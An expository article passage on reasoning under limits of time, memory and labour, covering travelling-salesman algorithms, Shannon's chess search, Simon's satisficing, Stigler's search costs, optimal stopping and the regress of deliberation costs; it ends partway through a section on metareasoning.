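# Bounded and unbounded procedures: reasoning under hard limits of time, memory and labour

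## What makes a procedure bounded or unbounded

A procedure is a definite method for getting from a problem to an answer, whether a person, an organisation or a machine carries it out. A bounded procedure always stops within a stated limit on time, memory or labour, while an unbounded one has no limit on the resources it may use before it answers. Economists, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers all study the contrast because, for many problems, finding the best answer takes far more of these resources than finding a fairly good one.

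A dispatcher has ten minutes to plan a van's round trip through 20 stops, counting the depot. Computer scientists call this the travelling salesman problem, and it is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. One way to find the shortest trip is to try them all. Any of 19 stops can come first, any of the remaining 18 second, and so on, and a loop has the same length in either direction, so there are 19!/2 routes to compare, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years. The dispatcher could instead follow the rule "drive to the nearest unvisited stop". This requires looking at 19 distances from the depot, then 18 from the next stop, and so on, for a total of 190, which a quick worker could do by hand in the ten minutes. The route may well be poor, because the rule tends to leave a few scattered stops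 for the end.

The dispatcher can find the best tour well within the ten minutes, without spending two years or settling for a rule of thumb, by using an exact method that Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published in 1962. Dallant and Kozma (2026) explain in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* that the method relies on the fact that the opening stretch of a best tour must itself be in the best order. If the shortest trip starts depot, A, B, C, D, then no other order of A, B and C gets the van to D by a shorter route, because swapping that order in would shorten the whole trip. So the procedure keeps only the shortest of the six ways to reach D through A, B and C, and skips the more than a trillion full routes that begin with each of the other five.

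Weisstein, in *Held-Karp Algorithm*, writes this as a recurrence. Number the stops 1 to n, with the depot as 1, and let c_ij be the distance from i to j. Let D(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits exactly the stops in S and ends at j. Then

$$D(S,j)=\min_{i\in S\setminus\{j\}}\bigl[D(S\setminus\{j\},i)+c_{ij}\bigr]$$

The procedure fills a table with these values, working from the smallest sets up to the largest, and finally adds the drive home. There are at most n × 2ⁿ entries and each takes at most about n steps, so the work grows as n² × 2ⁿ. For 20 stops that is about 420 million steps, which take less than half a second at a billion steps per second. The procedure needs more memory than exhaustive search, because the table can run to 21 million entries, while exhaustive search has to store only the best route so far.

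Whether a problem fits a budget therefore depends on the method as well as the problem. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right only if the laptop tries every route, which would take roughly 800 years at a billion routes a second; Held–Karp would take about two seconds. The Waterloo team and its collaborators used methods that rule out large groups of routes at once to find a tour of all 81,998 bars and prove that no shorter one exists. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a smaller problem from the same project, a tour of 383 mountain peaks, was solved exactly in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer.

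Faster machines alone would have done much less. In *Dynamic programming treatment of the travelling salesman problem*, Bellman (1962) put the limit of the table method at 17 cities. At eight bytes an entry, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold the table for at most 26 cities, nine more after six decades of hardware improvements.

Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, describes a more extreme case. In 1952 mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a computer to search for a partner to a 10 × 10 latin square, a grid in which every digit appears once in each row and column. Laying the two squares over each other had to produce every pair of digits exactly once. They switched the machine off after many hours, knowing that a complete search would take several hundred years more. E. T. Parker's 1959 program placed all ten copies of a digit together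 instead of filling the grid entry by entry. It finished in under a minute on a slow computer and found exactly one partner. Knuth estimates that it was about 100 billion times faster.

### Time, memory and labour

A time budget caps elapsed time or, for a computer, the number of steps. A memory budget caps how much the procedure may store at once. A labour budget caps person-hours, or counted operations such as calls to an expert or to a software tool. *Computational Limits*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adds numerical accuracy, because computers cannot represent every real number exactly. One can treat this as a limit on the memory available for each number.

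A procedure can use less of one budget by using more of another, but the increase may exceed the second limit. At 26 stops the laptop's table fills about 14 gigabytes after some 45 seconds, so memory runs out while most of the ten minutes remains. This is typical, and Dallant and Kozma call exponential memory a greater practical obstacle than exponential time. They describe a 1987 method by Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah that uses very little memory. It tries every possible choice of which half of the stops come first, then treats each half in the same way, and its time grows roughly as 4ⁿ. For 20 stops the leading term of that bound is about 1.1 trillion steps, or eighteen minutes at a billion steps a second, so the dispatcher could not count on an answer before the van left. Dallant and Kozma's own method falls between the table and the 1987 method, with memory growing roughly as 1.41ⁿ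 and time as 2.53ⁿ.

Extra labour shortens a calculation only up to a point. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) considers a firm that has to add up a long list of numbers and can hire any number of adders. Each addition combines two figures, so 1,000 figures take at least ten rounds however many adders share the work. Radner treats the resulting delay as a problem in its own right, since a production plan that takes a year to compute will probably be obsolete before it is ready.

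More vans make the routing harder, because the dispatcher must also decide which customers share a van. The obvious exact method tries every possible last route for every set of customers, and its running time grows as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of customers. *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (Mai, 2026) reduces this to 2ⁿ for identical vans, however large the loads and distances. For a given set of customers and number of vans, the total empty space is the same however the dispatcher divides the load. Some van must have at least the average share of that space, and treating its route as the last one lets many customer sets share a single computation. With 20 customers, the leading terms 3ⁿ and 2ⁿ are about 3.5 billion and 1 million. Mai notes that for a single van, nobody has yet found an exact algorithm for ordinary computers with a running time whose base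 is below 2.

### What a bounded procedure may give up

The optimality gap is the difference in value between the best possible answer and the answer a procedure returns. The Korean bar tour is an unusually clear example. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds' walking within an hour of receiving the data, and one of 15,386,177 seconds the next day. The second tour was optimal, though nobody could be sure of that for another two months. The first tour's gap was therefore 13,813 seconds, a little under four hours on a walk of 178 days, or 0.09 per cent. The computation used roughly 44 years of processor time, and nearly all the work after the first day went into the proof.

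Usually the best answer is unknown, so the gap between it and the answer found is unknown too. But one can often compute a limit on how large the gap could be. The Waterloo team did this by relaxing the problem so that, in effect, half a walker could take each branch of a fork. The relaxed problem still allows every genuine tour, so none can be shorter than its optimum. A dispatcher with a 100-kilometre route and a lower bound of 97 kilometres knows that a better route could save at most 3 kilometres.

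When outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure of value is expected utility, V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), where u(xᵢ) is a number for how good outcome xᵢ is and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose the motorway route takes five hours nine times in ten and eight hours otherwise, while the back roads always take five and a half. The motorway averages 5.3 hours and is the better choice if every hour matters equally. If a major customer cancels whenever the van takes more than six hours, the back roads may be better, because utility measures what the dispatcher cares about and need not be proportional to hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the standard justification, which is that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising such a sum. Under uncertainty, the optimality gap is a difference in expected utility.

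### Limits, prices and missing facts

If a delivery van must leave at eight, the dispatcher faces a hard limit, and a plan that arrives at five past is worthless. If the van can wait but the driver is paid by the minute, the dispatcher faces a resource cost that grows with time, but no deadline. Under a hard limit B, the best procedure is the one with the highest expected utility among those that finish in time t ≤ B. Under a penalty c per unit of time, it is the one with the highest expected utility minus c × t. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents plots an example with a time penalty, in which answers improve in jumps while the penalty grows steadily. The best time to act is after about 2.5 units, and after 4.3 units the agent would have done better to act on its initial guess. A time penalty alone doesn't guarantee that a procedure will stop, because the dispatcher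 may keep expecting another minute of planning to be worth more than the wages.

Models often include both a hard limit and a penalty for using resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives a formula for the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, that a person could use. It considers only heuristics that the person's brain can run, which is a hard limit, and subtracts a penalty for the time and resources each one takes. A hard limit can also create an opportunity cost. If the ten minutes must cover three vans, every minute spent on one is a minute lost to the other two. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) is based on this opportunity cost and requires language models to spread one budget over several problems.

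Limited computation differs from limited information, although both leave the dispatcher unsure which route is best. If a bridge is closed and nobody has reported it, the dispatcher lacks information that no calculation can reveal. Once the dispatcher has all 190 distances, they determine the shortest route, but it still has to be worked out. Radner makes the same distinction between uncertainty about events, such as whether it will rain in New York tomorrow, and uncertainty about logic, such as the value of a particular digit of π.

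The standard theory of rational choice, which Radner traces mainly to the statistician Leonard Savage, handles uncertainty about events well and can be extended to cover the costs of gathering facts. Radner calls this extension "costly rationality" and reserves "truly bounded rationality" for people who do not know everything that follows from what they know. Savage acknowledged this difficulty in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he observes that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to obey the theory fully, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

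Halting eventually does not make a procedure bounded in any useful sense. Knuth describes a family of simple logical statements about whole numbers whose truth a machine can always determine in finitely many steps. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved that any circuit that can do this for every such statement of up to 617 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ components, far more than the number of protons and neutrons in the known universe.

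The large tour computations show a milder, more common form of the problem. By the University of Waterloo's rough estimates, a tour of 49,603 American historic sites took roughly 231 years of processor time, and a tour of 81,998 Korean bars took 44. The team had changed its strategy between the two, and it wonders whether the new methods were just lucky. Nobody could have predicted the processor time from the number of stops. Held–Karp is slower on most sizeable inputs, but its step count is known before it starts. Exhaustive search also has a known step count. A procedure is bounded only relative to a limit on resources, so exhaustive search would be bounded for 20 stops if someone had two years to run it.

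### Forced limits and chosen ones

The departure time and the laptop's memory are limits forced on the dispatcher, but designers also set limits when nothing forces them to. Radner's example is the testing of artillery shells, which can be fully tested only by firing them, and firing destroys them. Before accepting a lot of, say, 1,000 shells, the US Army would typically fire a fixed number and accept the lot if few enough failed. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed deciding after every shot whether to accept the lot, reject it or fire another. Under certain conditions, this used significantly fewer shells than any fixed number would for the same reliability. The Army had chosen its own hard limit, and treating each shell as a cost instead worked better. The fixed number presumably had advantages, such as a total cost known in advance and an instruction that any inspector could follow.

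A procedure under a forced limit can only be judged by how well it does within that limit, but if the limit was chosen, its results can also be compared with what a looser limit would have achieved. The same limit can be both forced and chosen. If the depot manager made the ten-minute rule, the firm chose it, but it is forced on the dispatcher.

This sense of "bounded" differs somewhat from what most writers mean by "bounded rationality". Herbert Simon coined that term in the 1950s for choice within the information and computing power that people actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it now covers many descriptions of how human judgement departs from the ideal. One is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choice among gambles, in which losses weigh more than equal gains (about twice as much, on the average of published estimates). The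 model describes how people value outcomes but includes no limits on time, memory or labour. A bounded procedure also need not make mistakes. For example, Held–Karp on 20 stops finishes well within the dispatcher's ten minutes and returns the shortest possible route.

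## Chess programs, satisficing and the price of search, 1950–1961

In 1950 nobody knew a practical method for playing perfect chess. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed that perfect play is easy to define. Both players see the whole board and luck plays no part, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if neither side makes a mistake. To find out which, a machine could follow every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, which must come because 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, and then work backwards from the final positions. A position is a win for White if White is to move and at least one move leads to a known win for White, or if Black is to move and every move leads to one.

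Shannon assumed that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move; the figure works out to about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Many lines pass through the same positions, which Shannon estimated to number roughly 10⁴³, so a table with one entry per position would save a great deal of work, much as the Held–Karp table does for routes. At one entry per microsecond, the table would still take about 3 × 10²⁹ years to fill.

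Perfect play is sometimes possible even when the number of possible games is huge. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from several piles. If you write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, the player about to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. Westinghouse built a machine that used this test to play perfectly. Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a test for chess, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

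He proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating who was ahead. His illustrative formula gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The machine assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. Looking one move ahead for each side, White therefore chooses the move i that achieves

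$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, and f is the score. In Shannon's example White has three moves, whose worst outcomes are +1, −7 and −6, and plays the first.

Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. At a microsecond each, this takes nearly 17 minutes a move, or more than ten hours for the machine's half of a 40-move game. Shannon also expected such a program to play badly, because a search of fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen, the formula shows White far ahead, even when Black can take White's queen on the next move.

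Shannon suggested following each line until the position was fairly quiet, but always for at least two moves and never for more than, say, ten. He also suggested that the machine concentrate on forceful moves, such as checks and captures, and ignore most of the others. It might then discard a strong move that looks like a blunder, such as one that leaves a piece apparently open to capture when the opponent cannot safely take it. Human masters are selective too. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud, and in one of his experiments a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

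A program that always looks three moves ahead finds the best move in a made-up game that ends after three moves and is scored by the formula. How good that move is in real chess depends on the formula, and the program has no equivalent of the Waterloo team's lower bound to limit how far the move might fall short of the best one. Shannon's paper still became the basis of most early chess programs, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, which dates the first full working program to 1958.

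### Satisficing

Shannon remarked in passing that people might be satisfied with a machine that designed good electrical filters, even if the filters were not always the best possible. Herbert Simon built a general theory of choice on the same attitude. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to what he called the "global rationality" of economic theory. A globally rational person knows every option, its possible outcomes and usually their probabilities, ranks all outcomes on one consistent scale and computes which option is best. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

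Simon's alternative reduces the value of an outcome to two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house may regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon argued that the two offers may never be available at once. If buyers turn up one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next, it is enough to know whether each offer is satisfactory. The two-level scale may also be a fair approximation if extra money soon stops mattering much.

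If outcomes are rated only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, a person can examine options in turn and take the first satisfactory one. Simon thought chess players often do this, looking for a few clearly won positions and then for a move that forces one of them, instead of scoring every position. He tried the method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side might allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, but he had to examine fewer than 100. He did not report how good the chosen moves were.

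The method also works for goals that have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much salary a warmer winter is worth. They can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three.

Psychologists already called such a standard the aspiration level, and Simon had it rise and fall as they had observed. People ask for more when they easily find satisfactory options and for less when they keep failing, though they may also search more widely. When Simon gave students and friends a problem with an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer options instead of choosing among those he had allowed.

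Satisficing need not be bounded if the standard for an acceptable option stays fixed. A seller who holds out for $15,000 for a house when nobody will pay more than $12,000 will never sell it. If the seller lowers the acceptable price as the weeks go by, the house will eventually sell, but guaranteeing a sale by a given date also requires a rule for how fast the price must fall.

Simon's 1956 paper introduced the word "satisfice" and shifted attention from the chooser's limits to the structure of its environment. Collins (2012), in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later summary that fairly simple choice mechanisms can keep an organism alive as it searches a maze to meet several needs it cannot weigh against one another. Simon compared this with natural selection, in which survivors only have to be fitter than their competitors. The comparison is loose because competitors set the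 standard in natural selection, while a satisficer's standard comes from its own experience.

### What another quote is worth

In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler treated search as an expense that a buyer should control like any other. After ordinary haggling, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959. The average was $2,436, with a standard deviation of $42. A buyer could find the cheaper dealers only by visiting them, and each visit took time.

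Stigler's rule is to add visits until the expected saving from one more equals its cost. The savings shrink quickly. If half of all sellers charge $2 and half charge $3, a buyer expects to pay $2.50 after asking one seller, $2.25 after two and about $2.13 after three. If the Chevrolet prices follow a normal curve, Stigler's figures imply that the second dealer saves the buyer about $24 on average, the third $12, the fourth $8 and the fifth $6. A buyer who puts the cost of a visit at $7 should plan to visit four dealers.

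Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many visits to make. As with Wald's artillery shells, it is often better to decide after each result whether to continue.

### Paying for offers and running out of them

Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ones were, and each costs 0.02 to obtain. If the seller already has an offer of a, another helps only if it is higher. The chance of that is 1 − a, and the average improvement when it happens is (1 − a)/2. The seller should stop when the product of the two no longer exceeds the cost:

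$$\frac{(1-a)^2}{2}=0.02,\qquad a=0.8$$

So the seller should accept the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five qualifies, so the search takes five offers on average and costs 0.1. The accepted offer averages 0.9, leaving a net value of 0.8. The net value equals the threshold because a seller holding an offer of exactly 0.8 does equally well, on average, by accepting it or continuing.

A seller who fixes the number of offers in advance, as Stigler's buyer does, gets a worse result. The best of n offers averages n/(n + 1). The sixth offer raises that average by 1/42, or about 0.024, which is more than its cost of 0.02, but the seventh would add only 1/56, or about 0.018. The seller therefore buys six offers and is left with an average of 6/7 − 0.12, or about 0.737, after paying for them. The result is worse because the seller keeps paying for offers even after an excellent early one,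 and has to stop after six even if all of them are poor.

Now let the offers be free, but allow only five, and suppose that the seller cannot go back to an offer after refusing it. Let v(n) be the average result when n offers remain. The seller must take the last one, so v(1) = 0.5. When n + 1 remain, the seller should accept the next offer if it exceeds v(n), the value of waiting. This happens with probability 1 − v(n), and the accepted offer then averages (1 + v(n))/2. Otherwise the seller waits and gets v(n) on average. Adding the two cases gives

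$$v(n+1)=\frac{1-v(n)^2}{2}+v(n)^2=\frac{1+v(n)^2}{2}$$

The values are 0.5, 0.625, 0.695, 0.742 and 0.775. The seller should accept the first offer only if it is above 0.742, the second above 0.695, the third above 0.625 and the fourth above 0.5, and must take the fifth whatever it is. A seller who could see all five offers and keep the best would average 5/6, or 0.833, which is 0.058 more than the 0.775 expected by a seller who cannot go back to earlier offers.

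| Rule | Cost per offer | Offers seen | Average net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the first offer of at least 0.8 | 0.02 | 5 on average, no maximum | 0.800 |
| Buy six offers and keep the best | 0.02 | 6 | 0.737 |
| Lower the threshold each time, no going back | 0 | 2.7 on average, 5 at most | 0.775 |
| See five offers and keep the best | 0 | 5 | 0.833 |

When a seller pays for each offer and there is no limit on the number of offers, the threshold stays at 0.8, because the next offer always costs the same and comes from the same range, and the money already spent can't be recovered. Under a hard limit, each refusal uses up one of the remaining chances, so waiting is worth less and the seller should accept less. A seller who can get at most five offers, pays 0.02 for each and can't return to a refused one should start with a threshold of 0.696 and lower it to 0.48 by the fourth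 offer, for an average of 0.722. If the limit is large enough, the starting threshold is close to 0.8.

When there is a charge but no limit, about one search in nine continues past ten offers, and no number of offers is certain to be enough, so a seller who must move out by the end of the month needs the falling threshold.

### The dispute over satisficing

Simon had already solved a problem with a hard limit in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where someone must sell a house by a final day. The seller sets an acceptance price each day and, if the house is still unsold on the final day, sets one low enough to be sure of a buyer. The best acceptance price on any day is the average price the seller would get by refusing that day's offers and choosing optimally afterwards. The seller can calculate these prices by working back from the final day, as in the recursion for five offers.

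These acceptance prices look just like aspiration levels. A satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 0.8 makes the same choices as an optimiser who pays 0.02 an offer. One could conclude that satisficing is only optimisation by someone who counts the cost of searching. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, accepted the mathematics but complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He pointed out that he had shown the equivalence first, using the sale of a house. (The lecture places the example in the 1956 paper, but it is in the 1955 appendix.)

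Simon objected that the searcher lacks the information needed to calculate the best acceptance price. Although using an acceptance price only requires comparing it with an offer, calculating the best one requires what he called "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on all later days. A seller without this information can start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust the price until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

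If offers run only from 0 to 0.7, a seller who calculated a threshold of 0.8 on the earlier assumption keeps paying 0.02 per offer and never sells, while a seller who lowers the standard after repeated failures eventually sells. But if the assumption is right, the exact threshold hardly matters, because any fixed threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 leaves at least 0.75 on average, which is within 0.05 of the optimum and better than buying six offers.

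Simon's doubts went back to a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly and kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook answer was to shift money until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. Simon concluded that the managers could not do this, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved. The managers also saw playgrounds differently, one as a green space in a grey city and the other as a place for children to play with adult help.

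Even Stigler seems to have misjudged the return from further search. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Stigler forte* (1982) quotes him saying that a car buyer who had visited five Chicago dealers would probably save only a few dollars by visiting 15 more. His own 1961 figures for a normal curve, applied to the 1959 spread of Chevrolet prices, imply that visiting just five more would save about $16.

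In the 1970s Simon put the disagreement in more general terms in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He called behaviour substantively rational if it suits a person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional needs is the substantively rational choice, however someone finds it. Procedural rationality concerns how a person or a computer could find that diet, or a reasonably good one, with acceptable effort. Simon granted that one can describe satisficing as optimisation by weighing the effort of computation against its return. But someone still has to devise a procedure that people can carry out, and deciding how long to search also takes effort.

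The best reply to Simon is that people may end up near the optimum without calculating it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, quote Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that economists should judge a theory's assumptions by whether its predictions are accurate enough, since assumptions are never realistic. This argument gives no reason to expect uninformed searchers to behave like optimisers, but Simon's own model does. If aspirations rise after easy success and fall after failure, someone who searches often may settle near 0.8 without knowing the probabilities. Simon conceded that in long-run equilibrium this might be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included.

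Stigler also thought that buyers generally have some idea of how widely prices vary, which is what they need to decide how long to search. They do not need to know which dealers are cheap, and that knowledge can go out of date quickly. The price rankings of Chicago's Chevrolet dealers in February and August 1959 had a correlation of only 0.33, and the correlation for Ford dealers was zero.

The reply is convincing for people who repeatedly face similar choices, such as grocery shoppers, but less so for a family selling its only house, which may get a handful of offers in a market quite unlike the one it bought in. Stigler left others to explore the case of a buyer entering a wholly new market. One could assume that such a buyer assigns probabilities to possible spreads of prices and revises them after each quote. The buyer would then be an optimiser again, but would face a harder calculation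 than the one Simon said people could not do.

Friedman's defence also depends on what the theory is for. An economist may be able to predict car prices by assuming that buyers act as if they had worked out the best search. A programmer cannot make a computer play chess as if it had searched 10¹²⁰ lines, and has to give it instructions it can finish. Artinger and colleagues conclude that optimisation sets the standard when all the options, outcomes and probabilities are known, as they are in the offers example. When they are not, or when finding the best option takes too much computation, as in chess, satisficing can do better than more complex strategies.

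Simon used optimisation himself when he could simplify the calculation enough. In 1960 he published a method with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth for setting a factory's production when sales fluctuate. They assumed that all costs were quadratic functions, which reduced a very demanding calculation to a simple linear rule. The rule needed only the average of forecast sales, so managers could ignore the rest of the probability distribution. The answer was optimal for the simplified factory and possibly good enough for the real one. Simon counted this as satisficing, along with methods that keep a more realistic model and look for an acceptable answer. This definition is so broad that it covers almost any practical use of optimisation, which makes it hard to say what evidence would show that someone was not satisficing.

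## Paying for thought and the infinite regress, from 1967

In Stigler's model, a car buyer bears a cost for each visit to a dealer but none for working out how many visits to make. In 1967 Savage asked what happens to the theory of rational choice when that calculation has a cost too. His example was a bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and computing it would cost $20. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1 on average, while computing the digit leaves the bettor $10 worse off, so the bettor should guess.

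Yet expected utility theory does not let the bettor give each digit a probability of one-tenth. The rules of probability assign probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what a person knows, and the digit follows from the definition of π. The correct digit must therefore get probability 1 and the other nine 0, but only someone who has computed the digit knows which one is correct. In the draft that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

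Several approaches let the bettor be unsure. The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, builds on work by the philosophers Ian Hacking and Jaakko Hintikka. In his model, the bettor treats some logically impossible states of the world as possible, such as one in which the digit is 3 when it is 8, and thinking rules these states out just as gathering facts rules out others. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, showed how to derive such a set of states from a person's preferences. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals too little to identify it. The bettor can then be unsure what the accomplice knows without contradiction, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this changes the question.

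Good noted in 1952 that applying rational rules takes time and effort. In 1967 he formalised the principle that free information never hurts a decision-maker. The standard view, which the philosopher Gregory Wheeler calls "lore", is that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost. In 1971 Good gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility after deducting the cost of deliberation. In the π example, knowing the digit raises the bettor's average winnings from $1 to $10, so a type II bettor computes it only if doing so costs less than $9.

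### The regress

In one of Lipman's examples, a person chooses between $100 and a payment that is $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. A 500-digit number picked at random has about one chance in 1,150 of being prime, so the payment averages $199.83. Checking first would let the person take the $100 if the number is prime, which adds about 9 cents on average. Under Type II rationality, the person should therefore take the payment without checking if checking costs more than 9 cents. But calculating that figure requires a theorem about how common primes are and a few minutes of arithmetic, and a few minutes of most people's time is worth more than 9 cents. The person would have done better to skip this calculation, but could hardly have known that beforehand.

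To put the difficulty generally, let d be a procedure for making a decision, U(d) the expected utility of the option it selects and C(d) the cost of running it. Counting the cost of thought means replacing

$$\max_d U(d)\quad\text{with}\quad\max_d\,[U(d)-C(d)]$$

Finding the best d also takes thought. If e is a procedure for choosing among procedures, and d_e is the one it picks, the full problem seems to be

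$$\max_e\,[U(d_e)-C(d_e)-C(e)]$$

Choosing e costs something as well, and so on without end.

The later problems are usually harder. "Take this option without thinking" counts as a procedure, so there is at least one procedure for every option, plus all the ways of thinking first. The values of procedures are also harder to find. A dispatcher can measure a given route by adding up 20 distances, but would have to run Held–Karp to know exactly how much it would save this morning.

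In a 1996 survey of bounded rationality, the economist John Conlisk wrote the series as P, F(P), F²(P) and so on, where P is the original problem and F adds the cost of solving the previous one. He thought one could ignore the series after three or four steps because the problems became so convoluted. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, objects that a problem can be convoluted to state and still have important consequences, and that F²(P) is an odd place to stop because it may be harder to solve than P. Weatherson adds that until about 1996 economists tended to cite the regress as a reason to ignore deliberation costs, while later writers more often cited it as a reason to give up on optimisation and study how people actually decide. Both usually dealt with it in a sentence or two.

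Lipman took the regress much more seriously. He starts with a set of actions, D₀. An agent unsure which action is best has various ways of finding out, and adding these gives a larger set, D₁. The agent may also be unsure what resources those procedures use or how well they work, and adding the ways of finding that out gives D₂. The regress ends if some set already contains every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the set's members. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point.

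Lipman proved that the ordinary infinite sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … leads to a complete set if each computation has finitely many possible results, the number of steps has a finite limit, and no computation draws on more than some fixed number of levels. Without a limit on steps, a procedure could investigate the uncertainty at level 0, then level 1, then level 2 and so on forever, and it would belong to none of the sets in the sequence. Even a limit of two steps is not enough if a computation can have infinitely many results, because the agent could investigate a different level after each result. For these cases, Lipman continues the sequence past infinity, as set theorists do, and proves that it always reaches a complete set.

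One can then assume without contradiction that a limited agent chooses the procedure it believes is best, though it may be badly mistaken. The proof gives no way to construct the complete set or predict what the agent will believe about it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that such infinite hierarchies have much to do with the problems that people face. Lipman's answer was that the economist goes through the sequence to build a model, and the agent never does. That is fair, but it means the theorem shows only that economists' models are consistent, which doesn't help a dispatcher decide when to stop thinking.

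### Stopping without an answer

Weatherson argues that a person can act rationally without solving F(P), as long as their habits reliably match its solution. Weatherson's example is a shopper named David, who takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it has an obvious dent or leak, but checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Cracked eggs are fairly common and the carton is easy to open, while bad chickpeas are rare and almost impossible to detect from outside the can. David is rational because these habits suit the shop, even if he has never calculated whether they do. Anyone who follows rules must follow some of them without first consulting another rule, because otherwise they could never begin.

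Weatherson defends F(P) as the standard, rather than P or F²(P), by comparing limits on computation with limits on information. Economists expect people to choose as well as they can given what they know, not to choose whatever will in fact turn out best. Nobody thinks this raises a further problem of finding the best choice given one's ignorance of one's own ignorance, and then another after that. Weatherson thinks limits on computation deserve the same treatment, so people should do as well as they can with the information and computing power they have.

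This works well for judging David but less well for someone who has to choose his habits for him. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed judging rules from outside, by asking what a designer should build into a machine with limited resources. Comparing possible rules still takes work, but one comparison can serve many decisions. The economist Miles Kimball suggests that a shopper might spend one afternoon deciding how carefully to compare prices on every later trip. If that takes three hours and the shopper makes 300 trips, it adds 36 seconds to each. Weatherson thinks the afternoon would be better spent on something else, and that David is rational if he simply shops as he would have planned to.

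Jon Elster, a political theorist, proposed ending the regress at some level by satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that a satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order in which to examine the options and a rule for adjusting that level. People often deliberate about all three, so the regress starts again. Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately. Finding the best hotel booking, the best way of choosing a hotel and the best way of choosing that method are separate problems, and nobody has to solve them all at once. People probably face only the first few levels, because they are incapable of anything more elaborate, and if they do face a twelfth, it is probably rational to do nothing at that level.

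Thorstad also describes a way people may control their thinking with little effort. Many psychologists believe that people rely largely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something has gone wrong, instead of forming and analysing beliefs about their own reasoning. Such a feeling can stop a train of thought without starting another. How well this method works depends on how closely the feelings match actual mistakes.

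### How hard it is to plan one's thinking

Metareasoning is choosing which computations to perform and when to stop. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three simple versions of it, each with a fixed budget, are hard.

In one example, a newspaper has its orders by midnight and needs delivery routes for truck fleets in three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes and a program that can improve any of them if given time. The newspaper knows exactly how much money each period of computing would save in each city. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4 units.

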